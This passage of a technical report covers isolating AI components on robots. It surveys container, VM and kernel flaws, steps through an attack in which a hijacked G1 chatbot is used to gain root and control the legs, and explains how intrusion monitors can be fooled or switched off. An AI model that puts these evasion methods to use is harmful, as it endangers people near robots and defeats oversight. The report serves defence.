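No container setting helps if the flaw is in network code that the kernel runs itself. Anthropic found such a flaw in Linux's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and used it to run commands as root on test servers. An attacker who exploits this flaw starts in the kernel, outside any container. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes the test servers as using Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several networks. Most robots probably don't accept such connections, though a maker might want the feature for a robot that moves between Wi-Fi and a mobile network.

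### Flaws in the programs that build containers

Docker uses a small program, runc, to create each container's namespaces, limits and files. Because runc does this with root access, a mistake can leave a way out of the container before the container's own software starts. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, November 2025) announced three such mistakes. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of them to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

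A robot that runs Docker normally uses runc, so it was vulnerable until someone updated runc. These flaws are most useful to an attacker who supplies a container image or controls how a container starts, and less useful to one who has hijacked a chatbot that is already running. Robot developers are therefore most at risk when they download images from publishers they don't know, as in the attack that Shen and colleagues demonstrated on a robot arm.

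A container that runs an inference module also needs NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, if the robot has an NVIDIA chip. The toolkit connects the container to the graphics processor (GPU) and, like runc, does part of its work with high privileges. Two flaws in it could let an attacker run code with those privileges:

| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
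| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the older flaw at 9.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it important but not critical, because an attack needs certain conditions, and adds that one Red Hat AI product was safe because it connected containers to the GPU differently. The newer flaw is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports no suitable workaround, so owners needed the update.

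It is less clear whether these flaws affected robot computers. INCIBE says the older one affects the toolkit "for all platforms", which should include Jetson. A table of NVIDIA flaws hosted by ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, also gives "all" as the platform, but it lists the Jetson Orin and IGX Orin computers only under other flaws. Jetson computers can connect containers to the GPU in their own way, which may or may not include the faulty step. It is safer for a robot maker to assume that an old toolkit is vulnerable.

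Updates can also take a long time to reach robots. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes*, which concerns two other flaws, gives developers a choice between upgrading packages on a development kit and compiling the kernel from new source code. A manufacturer with a customised kernel has to compile the new source code, test that the robot still walks properly and then send the update to every owner.

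### A virtual machine that leaked

DepthFirst recommends moving untrusted software into microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel should still be confined to that partition. Three weeks after DepthFirst published this advice, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai showed that code in a microVM could read memory belonging to the host computer.

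Yibelo targeted Vercel, a cloud company that had offered a reward for breaking its sandboxes. Each specially made network packet carried back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the attacker could send any number of them. On laboratory copies of the system, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained full control of it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that nobody in the challenge read a customer's files and there was no sign of a real attack.

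The fault was in the Linux network code on Vercel's host computers, not in the microVM software. That code handled the packets that left each virtual machine, so the virtual machines still shared one large kernel beneath them. A robot maker who uses Linux itself to run virtual machines has the same weakness. CLARE and seL4 do not put Linux beneath their partitions, so a flaw in Linux's network code would give an intruder control of the networking partition at most.

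How well the boundaries hold therefore depends on how much code every partition has to trust. AI is making that code easier both to attack and to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that since AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, developers need proofs that their code has none. Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude models to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The central proof of seL4 took 11 person-years. If proofs took less work, robot makers could verify more of the code around a partition, such as the program that reads its messages, although nobody is close to proving the whole of Linux correct.

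On this evidence, a container can stop an attacker who cannot exploit a kernel flaw, and the published attacks on Unitree robots did not require one. But a container is a poor choice as the only barrier between an internet-connected chatbot and motors that can injure someone. That barrier needs to be a partition that relies on little underlying code, or a separate computer. HACMS is still the best evidence that such a partition can withstand skilled attackers, since its red team had root access on one side and could not reach the other.

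### What the eBPF bugs mean for monitors

Many security monitors for Linux use eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. An eBPF program can run every time a process makes a certain system call, so a monitor can detect immediately that the chatbot has started a shell. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the robot or expose its memory, so Linux checks each eBPF program with a component called the verifier before running it.

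The verifier calculates the range of values each variable could have at each step. Suppose a program uses a number to pick one entry from a list of four. The verifier should accept the program only if the number always lies between 0 and 3. A soundness bug is a mistake that makes the verifier accept an unsafe program. For example, the verifier might calculate a maximum of 3 when the number can reach 50, and the program could then read memory beyond the list. Lyu, Dwivedi and Bourgeat (2025) point out in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* that bugs can also make the verifier reject safe programs. On a robot, that could prevent the monitor from starting.

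Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about mistakes like these, in which software breaks its own rules without necessarily crashing. In one method it tests, a model constructs an informal proof that the code obeys a rule. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, in a trial on 21 known bugs in other software, the method found 8 when the model had to work out the rules itself and all 21 when researchers supplied the rules.

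Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Anthropic found more than a hundred soundness bugs when it applied this method to the eBPF verifier. One had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. Antipov doesn't say how many of the others an attacker could exploit, so the total doesn't show how many could be used to take over a robot. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes.

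An attacker has to load an eBPF program to exploit such a bug. Most current Linux distributions forbid this to ordinary accounts, and Docker's default settings forbid it even to root inside a container. An attacker who hijacks a data processor in an ordinary container therefore gains little from these bugs. The monitor is a more attractive target because it needs permission to load eBPF programs, and operators often run monitors in privileged containers. An attacker who takes over the part of the monitor that reads outside data could use a verifier bug to turn the monitor's rights into full control of the kernel.

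Developers can reduce this risk by loading the monitor's eBPF programs when the robot starts and then giving up the right to load more. They should also send alerts to another partition or computer straight away, before an intruder who reaches the kernel can switch the monitor off.

### Sharing a graphics processor

An inference module depends on a large GPU driver inside the kernel, and the GPU uses direct memory access (DMA). On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips, so the camera images a neural network is processing are not even physically separate from the rest of the robot's data.

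A GPU has its own page tables, which determine which memory each program can access. If the inference module and a video encoder both use the GPU, the driver writes separate tables for them. A flaw in the driver can therefore let one read the other's data, or give an attacker control of the kernel.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks the GPU's memory transfers, but how well it protects the robot depends on which software controls its tables. On a robot that runs only Linux, the kernel fills in the tables. They protect the kernel from a GPU that writes to the wrong place, but an attacker who has taken over the kernel can change them. If a hypervisor controls the tables instead, an attacker who exploits the GPU driver gains the AI partition and the GPU, but cannot use the GPU to overwrite the motor controller.

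The simplest design gives the whole GPU to the AI partition. That doesn't work if a safety program in another partition also needs the GPU, for instance to run a person detector. Some GPUs have hardware that can split them into separate instances, a feature NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each instance gets its own computing units, so a busy planner in one can't take them from a detector in another. On data-centre GPUs, each instance also has its own memory. The separation is likely to be weaker on a robot computer, where the GPU shares main memory with the rest of the system. MIG also doesn't remove the need to trust the GPU driver.

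Trusted execution protects a small amount of code and data from the rest of the robot's software, whereas a sandbox limits what the software inside it can do. The processor reserves an area for this code and data that even the main operating system can't read. Arm chips, which most robots use, usually do this with TrustZone. The reserved area is a good place to store an encryption key, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked neural network from issuing bad commands, and a vision-language-action model is far too large for the small systems that normally run there.

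Current robot computers offer much of this hardware. Jetson Thor has an IOMMU and can use TrustZone, and its published specifications list MIG. The older Jetson Orin has no MIG. IGX Thor, the industrial version, has the same number of processor cores, amount of memory and peak AI speed as Jetson Thor, so its GPU is probably the same. A developer still has to check that the installed driver supports each feature.

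IGX Thor has stronger options for separating safety functions. NVIDIA says it has IOMMU protection for both its main processor and its GPU, and a "safety island", a small processor on the same chip with its own power, clock and connections. Halos Core, NVIDIA's safety software for the computer, comes in two versions. One runs Linux alongside the safety island. The other adds a hypervisor, which runs Linux and the AI in one virtual machine and safety functions in another, on the commercial operating system QNX. Both were in early access when NVIDIA announced them. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using IGX Thor in its system for detecting people.

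This is close to what advocates of hard partitions want, and it comes from a leading supplier of robot computers. But NVIDIA's evidence concerns functional safety, which deals with hardware faults and design mistakes. The company reports inspections by certification bodies but no attempt by attackers to break out of the Linux virtual machine. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether the QNX side can use part of the GPU.

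### Five defences against the chat_go attack

In August 2026, Laflamme published an attack on the G1 through its chatbot, chat_go. INCIBE describes each step, which makes the attack useful for comparing defences. The comparison below is inferred from that description, and nobody has rebuilt a G1 with these defences and repeated the attack. Each row assumes that the attacker has completed the steps above it.

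| Step | Authentication | Container | Topic permissions | Partition | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send DDS messages through the bridge | Stops strangers | No effect | Can block the restart command | No effect | May notice an unusual command |
| Obtain the fixed key | No effect | Hides the file | No effect | Hides the file | Unlikely to notice |
| Place a file in the script folder | Stops strangers | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | May notice the new file |
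| Run the file as root | Stops it if scripts need a signature | Limits the damage | May delay it | Limits the damage | May notice too late |
| Take control of the legs | No effect | Stops it unless the kernel has a usable flaw | Can block motor commands | Protects the motor controller | Can block unsafe motions |

The bridge lets the attacker send control messages, including one that restarts the service that runs scripts. SROS2 would not detect that these messages came from an attacker, because the bridge would sign them with its own certificate. But a phone app has no obvious reason to restart that service, so the bridge's permissions file could leave the command out. The attacker's file might then not run until the robot next restarted.

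A container, a partition or ordinary Linux file permissions could stop a hijacked program from reading the file that holds the fixed key. But if every G1 has the same key, an attacker can read it on their own robot, so hiding it on the victim's robot does not help. Trusted execution would help only if each robot had a different key.

A container around chat_go works best at the upload step, because it keeps chat_go from reaching the script folder. Putting chat_go and the script service in separate partitions would do the same, but would take much more work. If both ran in one large Linux partition, like the one in the first stage of the HACMS rebuild, the attack would work as before until it reached the partition's boundary.

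A monitor could detect the attack from the restart command, a new script or a program that the robot has never run before. But it might raise an alarm only after the file has run, when the attacker is already root and could disable a monitor on the same system. A motion check in a separate partition would keep working, but it would not stop the attacker from listening through the microphones.

The table's first row is the best argument for adding basic authentication before other defenses. A stranger who can use the bridge could probably make the robot walk without uploading anything, and a container or partition would let the request through. Requiring a login would stop this and block the first step of the longer attack. It would also take far less work than designing a new operating system.

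Other records support this view. INCIBE classes the G1's Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* attributes the 2025 Unitree flaw partly to fixed keys and a weak connection procedure. Almost two-thirds of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database could be exploited without logging in. A robot maker with one week for security work should probably use it to ensure that only the owner can send commands.

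Authentication may not protect devices from one another, even when each has valid credentials. Shark's robot vacuums each had a digital certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud, but a researcher found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could command others in the same region. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he took control of a second vacuum that he owned, and could get the live camera feed and Wi-Fi password on models that had them. Over 24 hours he saw the kind of reply associated with the command feature for about 674,000 serial numbers, though he did not try to take over those machines. The cloud correctly identified the connecting vacuum but did not limit what it could do. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions in its cloud in July 2026.

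A login also does not protect against a malicious image in front of the camera or a document that the owner uploads without knowing what it contains. Some code, such as the code that reads a robot's incoming Bluetooth messages, has to handle data from strangers before it can reject them. Because this code runs before the login, it needs a sandbox even on a robot whose authentication is otherwise sound.

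## What isolation costs in time, computing power and engineering

Logins, containers, partitions and monitors all use some of a robot's computing time and its engineers' time. Published benchmarks usually measure only one or two of these effects, so results that seem to conflict often describe different things. One test might report the average message delay and another the worst. Others measure jitter (variation in delay) or throughput (the number of messages or amount of data a system can handle per second). Memory, power and engineering work also matter, but few researchers measure the last two.

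### A timing budget

A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) has 1,000 microseconds for each cycle. In a made-up example, it might spend 100 microseconds reading the joints, 400 calculating a correction and 100 sending it, which leaves 400. A partition boundary that adds 10 microseconds takes 1 per cent of the cycle and fits easily. A container that adds 2 milliseconds does not fit, because the delay is twice as long as the cycle. But a planner that produces a new path every 100 milliseconds could run in that container and lose only 2 per cent of its time.

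Developers of motor loops need to know the worst delay an isolation boundary adds, as well as the average. In a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, a boundary might add 10 microseconds to each of 999 cycles and 1,500 to the next. The average delay is then about 11.5 microseconds, but the loop overruns its 1,000-microsecond period once a second.

A large percentage increase can also amount to a small delay. *Interference-free Operating System* (2024) cites a study in which virtualisation increased round-trip communication and wake-up delays by more than 200 per cent, but tripling a 2-microsecond delay would add only 4 microseconds. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system, passing a message between partitions took at most 3.7 microseconds. Another option is a separate real-time processor core. *QFabric* (2026) cites measurements showing that signals sent through shared memory between such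 a core and Linux took less than a microsecond.

### Jiao, a robot arm controller in three partitions

A partition can also make a motor loop run more regularly. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a six-joint industrial robot arm. Some of them work for OpenMind, a robot company that helped fund the research and supplied the workload.

Jiao uses an existing hypervisor, Jailhouse, to divide one chip into three partitions:

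- The Linux partition runs ROS 2, the perception software and the user's applications.
- The real-time partition runs the motor loop and has direct access to EtherCAT, the network that connects the controller to the motors.
- The Safe IO Cell controls the brakes, the emergency stop and the circuits that enable the motors.

The Safe IO Cell checks for regular "heartbeat" messages from the other software and compares commands with limits engineers set in advance. If the heartbeats stop, it can disable the motors or apply the brakes, regardless of what the motor loop is sending over EtherCAT. Jailhouse starts after Linux, so an intruder who had already altered Linux might be able to interfere with the setup of the partitions.

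The partitions communicate through shared memory. Each message carries a checksum, a sequence number and the time it was sent, and the receiver uses them to detect four kinds of fault:

| Fault | How the receiver detects it | Response to a brief fault | Response to a lasting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted message | Checksum | Discard it and try again | Safe stop |
| Repeated or out-of-order message | Sequence number | Discard it | Restricted operation |
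| Late message | Time sent | Restricted operation | Safe stop |
| Missing message | Timeout or lost heartbeat | Try again | Safe IO Cell takes over |

This method comes from industrial safety standards, which deal mainly with accidents. The checksum uses no secret key, so an intruder who controls Linux can calculate a correct one for a false message. The Safe IO Cell's limits would still apply to the values in that message.

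To measure timing, Yen and colleagues recorded ten minutes of EtherCAT traffic without partitions and ten minutes with them, using the same workload. The motor loop ran at 1 kHz while perception software kept the chip busy. Jitter here means how far each cycle's length was from the median:

| Measure | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of jitter | 12.58 microseconds | 1.95 microseconds |
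| 99 per cent of cycles were within | 69.0 microseconds | 7.8 microseconds |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 microseconds | 32.8 microseconds |
| Cycles off by more than 50 microseconds | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

The partitions made the timing much steadier, although the arm had not missed a cycle without them. In the made-up budget above, a deviation of 321.5 microseconds would use up most of the spare time, while a deviation of 32.8 microseconds would leave room for a heavier workload. Yen and colleagues expect steadier timing to help joints move together, but they did not report whether the arm moved more accurately.

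Jiao et al. tested only one kind of workload and did not inject faults, so the experiment does not show how well the message checks or the Safe IO Cell work. They also give no figures for the delay between partitions, memory, power or engineering time, and do not state whether Linux had its real-time patch, PREEMPT_RT, in the test without partitions. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that this patch markedly improves ROS 2's timing and keeps delays within bounds. The patch might therefore provide some of Jiao's improvement without a hypervisor, but it would not contain an intruder.

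The jitter figures don't measure the computing capacity lost by reserving processor cores. If engineers reserve one core of a four-core chip for the motor loop, the AI loses a quarter of the chip's general computing capacity, even if the loop uses that core only a tenth of the time.

### Delays from containers

A container slows calculation only slightly because it does not run a second operating system. In *Performance Characterization of Containers in Edge Computing* (2025), Docker added about 0.56 per cent to the time for processor-heavy work and up to 1.3 per cent for memory-heavy work. But robot programs also exchange many messages, and the tests did not measure how containers affect a long chain of ROS 2 nodes.

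Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, did measure one. They divided Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, into eight containers holding 191 nodes in total. They compared this version with Autoware in one container and with no container, on a 16-core computer with an x86 processor and a 32-core computer with an Arm processor. Each version completed 100 simulated drives through Tokyo without other traffic. The researchers timed one chain of nodes from sensor data to driving command, in milliseconds:

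| Computer and set-up | Average | 99 per cent were below | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, no container | 195 | 516 | 1,438 |
| x86, one container | 185 | 301 | 554 |
| x86, eight containers | 179 | 383 | 903 |
| Arm, no container | 259 | 537 | 1,389 |
| Arm, one container | 257 | 390 | 607 |
| Arm, eight containers | 244 | 405 | 1,169 |

Autoware ran faster in containers, and on the x86 computer it used almost half as much memory. The average delay was shortest with eight containers, but the worst-case delay was shortest with one, so a developer who compared only averages would choose the version with longer extreme delays.

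Betz and colleagues could not fully explain why containers improved Autoware's performance. They suspect that containers kept other Linux processes from disturbing Autoware and kept related tasks on nearby cores. They tried to speed up the version without containers with real-time scheduling and patches. Autoware did not get enough processor time when it could use every core, and reserving some cores for Linux made Autoware slower.

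Their containers also shared the host's network and had no limits on processor time, so they were less isolated than a security engineer would want. The study is good evidence that dividing software into containers need not slow it down, but it does not measure how much a strict sandbox would slow it down. All six average delays were well above the 100 milliseconds that the researchers give as typically acceptable for a self-driving car.

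Other set-ups have been slower. *CSAR* (2026) cites recent work in which a mix of containerised and ordinary ROS 2 nodes had measurably more jitter and delay. *Smart Pointers and Shared Memory Synchronisation for Efficient Inter-process Communication in ROS* (Iordache, Fendyke and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on the first version of ROS. Moving two nodes from the same Docker container into separate ones raised the median delay by about 1 to 2 milliseconds for images sent over an ordinary network connection.

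Replacing the network connection with shared memory cut the median delay to about 220 microseconds, even for 16-megabyte images, and using separate containers made little difference to the delay. However, all the nodes used the same block of memory, so a hijacked node might be able to change images meant for other nodes, which would undo some of the benefit of separate containers.

Software that manages containers across several computers uses processor time and memory itself. Betz and colleagues used K3s, a small version of a system designed for data centres. In tests on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, *ROSCell* (2026) found that the computer coordinating a K3s group used eight times as much processor time and 1.77 times as much memory as its workers. A robot with one computer can avoid this overhead by starting its containers with Docker or systemd.

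### The price of separate processes

Isolating ROS 2 nodes that share a process means splitting the process up, which can cost more than the container itself.

In ROS 2, separate processes normally exchange images by copying them. The sender turns the image into a sequence of bytes, DDS carries the bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the image. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how each step adds processor work and delay. Nodes in the same process can skip these steps by passing the image's location in memory.

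Macenski, Soragna and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ROS 2 Node Composition in Robotic Systems*, compared running nodes in separate processes with running them in one process on a Raspberry Pi 4. Passing a message within a process took about 40 microseconds, whatever its size. With uncompressed 640-by-480 colour camera images, nodes in separate processes could not reach 20 frames a second. Nodes in one process reached 85 frames a second with ordinary messages and 415 when they passed only each image's memory location.

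The researchers also ran Nav2, a widely used navigation package with 15 nodes. Running the nodes in separate processes instead of one increased memory use by roughly 50 per cent, from 78 to 117 megabytes, and processor time by roughly 40 per cent, from the equivalent of 1.1 cores to about 1.5.

Memory use per process grows with the number of processes, because each one stores a record of all the others' connections. In a test with empty nodes, the second process added 2.1 megabytes and the twentieth added 4.3.

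A few dozen megabytes of memory hardly matter on a humanoid with 8 gigabytes, but some robots have far less. The iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot for developers, has less than 60 megabytes available and uses about 32 to run about ten nodes in one process. Macenski and colleagues estimate that separate processes would need roughly three times as much memory, so this robot could not have isolated each node.

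Newer software may reduce the overhead of isolation on larger robots. *ROS 2 Agnocast* (2025) describes how separate processes can share messages without copying them, even when the messages vary in size. Earlier tools that worked with ROS 2's standard interface required fixed-size messages, which are awkward for data such as lidar scans.

Developers can also group nodes by how much they trust them. A camera driver and a person detector could share a process, because an attacker who sends a malicious image might take over either one. The motion gate should have its own process. This grouping gives the robot its most important boundary and uses less memory than isolating every node.

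### Encryption and small messages

Mayoral-Vilches measured how encryption changed the average delay across a million messages on a local network. DDS Security, which SROS2 uses, multiplied the delay by 1.55. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel, multiplied it by 3.06, and the two together multiplied it by 4.19.

If an unprotected message took 200 microseconds, it would take 310 with DDS Security and 838 with both. The 838 microseconds would fill most of a 1 kHz cycle but less than 1 per cent of a 100-millisecond planning cycle. These are averages, so a developer would still have to measure the worst case.

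An older study, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018), found that the VPN usually reduced performance less than SROS2 did. It tested an early version of ROS 2 on virtual machines. SROS2 nearly doubled the delay in some wired tests and cut throughput by almost half over Wi-Fi. The two studies used different software and computers, so neither ranking is a safe guide for a new robot. A VPN also cannot replace SROS2, because it does not control which topics each program may use.

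In *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service*, Brodie, Hornburg and colleagues (2026) tested DDS on small computers like those in farm machinery. Each computer received about 22,020 updates a second without security, 6,520 when the computers signed the messages and 4,980 when they encrypted them. A 1 kHz loop that received one small update per cycle would need about a fifth of the rate measured with encryption, but the researchers did not measure whether each update would arrive on time.

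Signing messages without encrypting them did not always save time. When the receiver had to confirm delivery, the computers handled 3,800 signed updates a second, compared with 4,370 encrypted ones. A developer who leaves messages unencrypted to make the robot faster may therefore gain no speed.

Encryption slows small messages the most because part of the work is the same for every message. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found this on both wired and wireless links. A robot with 20 joints could therefore save time by sending all its joint readings in one message instead of 20. It can also keep encryption out of the motor loop if it doesn't send motor commands through DDS. Jiao's system could do this because its real-time partition commands the motors over EtherCAT.

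### Limiting memory traffic with ROSGuard

Heavy memory traffic from other programs can slow down the motor loop even when the loop has its own core. In *ROSGuard*, Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025) built a system that limits this traffic on an ordinary Linux robot. It caps memory bandwidth, the amount of data a program moves through cache or memory per second.

ROSGuard uses counters built into the processor. In the researchers' tests, each counted access moved 64 bytes, so a node that made 40,000 accesses in a millisecond would have moved 2.56 megabytes, a rate of 2,560 megabytes a second. With typical settings, ROSGuard works as follows:

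1. An important node tells the controller, a ROS 2 node on its own core, that it is starting a time-sensitive task.
2. Every millisecond, the less important nodes read their counters and send the results to the controller.
3. If a node has used more than its share, such as 30 per cent of the available bandwidth, the controller orders it to pause.
4. A high-priority empty loop takes over that node's core, so the node's normal work stops.
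5. Every 5 milliseconds, the controller renews each node's allowance and lets paused nodes continue.

On a Jetson AGX Orin, important programs ran almost as fast as they did alone. Background programs that used a lot of memory slowed down considerably, and a smaller allowance slowed them further.

Measuring the traffic also took 59 microseconds of the background node's time in every millisecond, or 5.9 per cent. Reading the counters took about 15 of those microseconds, and the researchers attribute the other 44 mainly to ROS 2 communication. The controller can avoid nearly all of this by reading the counters itself. That also reduced the time between a node exceeding its limit and pausing from just under 200 microseconds to less than 100.

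ROSGuard's controller needs its own core, which is a small loss on the 12-core Orin but takes up a quarter of the cores on a four-core chip. The tests used programs running on CPU cores, so they do not show whether ROSGuard could restrain a neural network running on the GPU.

Pausing a node with code that runs inside it is a poor defence against an intruder, because someone who had hijacked the node could ignore the order to pause. CLARE's bandwidth limits avoid this problem because they work beneath the operating system.

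### The running cost of monitoring

The delay a monitor adds depends on how it collects its data. Mayoral-Vilches cites an average of 3.3 microseconds for ros2_tracing, which records events inside ROS 2. That is about 0.3 per cent of a 1 kHz cycle. A gate that checks commands adds more delay. DATUM adds a quarter of a millisecond, which would take up 25 per cent of the same cycle but hardly matters for an occasional command from a ground station.

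Many monitoring tools subscribe to the topics they watch, so the robot has to send and process another copy of every message. On the iRobot Create 3, subscribing to all its topics from another computer could raise processor use from about 60 per cent to 80 per cent. *ros2probe* (2026) tested the standard ROS 2 tools under a load so extreme that the extra copies exceeded the network's capacity. The tools lost about 8.6 per cent of messages on a laptop and a Jetson, and 16.9 per cent on a Raspberry Pi. A monitor that loses messages at busy moments could miss an attack.

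The ros2probe tool avoids the extra subscription by observing traffic in the kernel, and it used far less processor time and memory.

Power use is the least studied overhead of isolation. The papers on Jiao, containerised Autoware, node composition and ROSGuard do not report how much extra electricity their designs use. Some designs probably waste power. ROSGuard's empty loop keeps a core busy while a node is paused. Any program that constantly checks shared memory for new messages also keeps a core busy.

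Benchmark settings can also hide a trade-off between power and time. Altonaga Puente and colleagues fixed the Orin's maximum processor speed, and the *ros2probe* tests ran the Jetson in its highest-performance mode. A robot that slows its processor to save its battery may have longer delays than these studies found.

### Devices, keys and updates

Engineers who partition a robot have to decide which partition owns each device. A hypervisor usually assigns a whole USB controller to one partition, so a camera and a motor interface connected to the same controller normally end up together. Separating them may require rewiring the robot or adding another controller. If two partitions need the network, one can own the port and forward the other's traffic, but the second then depends on the first for its connection.

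Each device also needs a driver for the operating system in its partition. *Interference-free Operating System* gives the cost of moving and maintaining software as one reason many older systems stay on Linux. Partitions can also be awkward to change later, because most fixed-partition systems set them before the robot runs. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) notes one exception, the Xen hypervisor, which can add, remove or move partitions without a restart.

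SROS2 adds the work of managing security files. Each enclave needs six, so a robot with eight enclaves has 48, and a fleet of 100 such robots has 4,800. Half are copies of shared certificates and rules, but the other 2,400 are keys, certificates and permissions for individual enclaves. Someone has to create these, deliver them safely and replace them when they expire or a robot's job changes. According to Mayoral-Vilches, SROS2 still needs improvements, including less downtime during such changes and graphical tools for non-roboticists.

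The work gets harder when machines come from different manufacturers. Brodie and colleagues suggest that a trusted industry body should sign the certificates for farm machinery. They also found that standard DDS permissions could not restrict a machine to its own entries within a shared topic. A seed drill could therefore read or change a sprayer's data, so they gave each machine a separate section.

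Containers can make updates easier. Betz and colleagues could rebuild and test one part of Autoware without rebuilding the rest. All eight containers started from the same base image, which held ROS 2 and other common software and, the researchers say, rarely needs rebuilding. That saves time during development, but a security fix in the common software does not reach a container until someone rebuilds and replaces that container. A robot with an up-to-date host can still run old, vulnerable libraries in its containers.

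Macenski and colleagues note that developers often run nodes in separate processes while working on them, so that one crash doesn't disturb the others and tools can examine one program at a time. The developers then combine the nodes to save resources as the software matures. A robot may therefore have less isolation when it reaches customers than it had in the laboratory.

Containers also interfere with debugging tools. To trace messages through Autoware, Betz and colleagues had to give every container access to certain files on the host and turn on tracing inside it. If developers leave such exceptions in place when the robot ships, an intruder may be able to use them.

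### When customers change the settings

Integrators, the engineers who install robots in factories, adjust the maker's configuration for each job, often without knowing how partitions or real-time software work. Yen and colleagues call this the "expertise asymmetry problem". They identify force limits and servo gains (which determine how strongly a motor reacts to an error in its position) as especially risky settings, because people change them often and mistakes can injure someone.

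In Jiao, integrators change these settings through an interface like the ordinary ROS one. If an integrator raises a force limit so that the arm can hold a heavier part, a service in the Linux partition checks the new value against the permitted range and sends it to the real-time partition. That partition checks the message, then either applies the whole change at once or rejects it and keeps the last accepted settings. Settings that depend on each other need to change together, because a motor could become unstable if it used one new gain with one old one.

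The integrator does not need to understand shared memory or message checks. But Yen and colleagues did not report a trial with integrators, so it is not known how many mistakes the interface would prevent. The application declares the permitted range itself. If its developer makes the range too wide, only the limits in the Safe IO Cell remain as protection, and someone who understands both the robot and the job still has to choose those limits.

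## Which computer and network signals reveal an intrusion

Monitoring is worthwhile only if the signals it collects change during an intrusion and stay fairly steady otherwise. Few signals on a robot do both. For example, processor load may rise suddenly because an intruder's program is running or because the robot is planning a route through a crowd.

### Processes and system calls

Most robots start the same programs every time they switch on, so an unfamiliar process is a useful warning. But updates, automatic restarts and engineers who log in also start processes. In the 2026 attack through the G1's chatbot, the service that ran the uploaded file routinely ran scripts, so a monitor would have needed to check which script it ran.

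System calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, can reveal an intrusion that starts no new process. For example, a hijacked image decoder has to make a system call to open a file of Wi-Fi passwords. Programs can make thousands of these calls a second, so monitors usually record only a few kinds, such as those that open files, start programs or make connections.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of recording such events with eBPF on a 24-core server. Recording added roughly 1 per cent to the processor time of a workload that kept starting programs, 1 to 2 per cent for one that accepted network connections, and 7 to 9 per cent for one that created files. Each workload repeated one action 50,000 times, so the overhead should be much lower on a robot that rarely creates files.

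A monitor can also run inside the kernel and check each event against a policy. The tool in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) took 149 nanoseconds per check on a laptop, about 11 per cent of the 1,318 nanoseconds that the operation being checked took on its own. At that speed, a robot that opened 1,000 files a second would spend about 0.15 milliseconds of each second on checks.

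Attackers can mislead some of these monitors without root access. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name. If the monitor reads the name at the start of the call, the attacker can change the name before the kernel uses it. The monitor then records a harmless file while the kernel opens a secret one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one such address.

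A monitor can avoid this by using the kernel's security hooks, which run after the kernel has made its own copy of the name. eBPF programs have been able to use these hooks since Linux 5.7, but attaching the programs to a single container requires Linux 6.0. A Jetson with JetPack 6 uses Linux 5.15, so it supports the hooks but not attachment to a single container.

### Hashes of files and AI models

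A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. A monitor can compare current hashes with a stored list to detect changes to a program, a settings file or a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Laflamme warned that an intruder on the G1 could replace an AI model, and comparing hashes is the most direct way to detect this.

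Authorised updates also change hashes, so the maker has to send a new signed list of hashes with each update. A robot that keeps learning while it works changes its own weights, so it needs a different check. Large models also take time to read. For example, a hypothetical model with 7 billion two-byte weights fills 14 gigabytes, which takes seven seconds to read from a drive at 2 gigabytes a second. Reading the model could also slow other programs by using memory bandwidth, so it is best done before the robot starts to move.

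Hashing a model's file does not check the copy already in memory. An attacker could also swap the file, let the robot load it and restore the original before the next check. Houssel and colleagues describe the same weakness in monitors that compare occasional snapshots of the file system.

### Load and hardware counters

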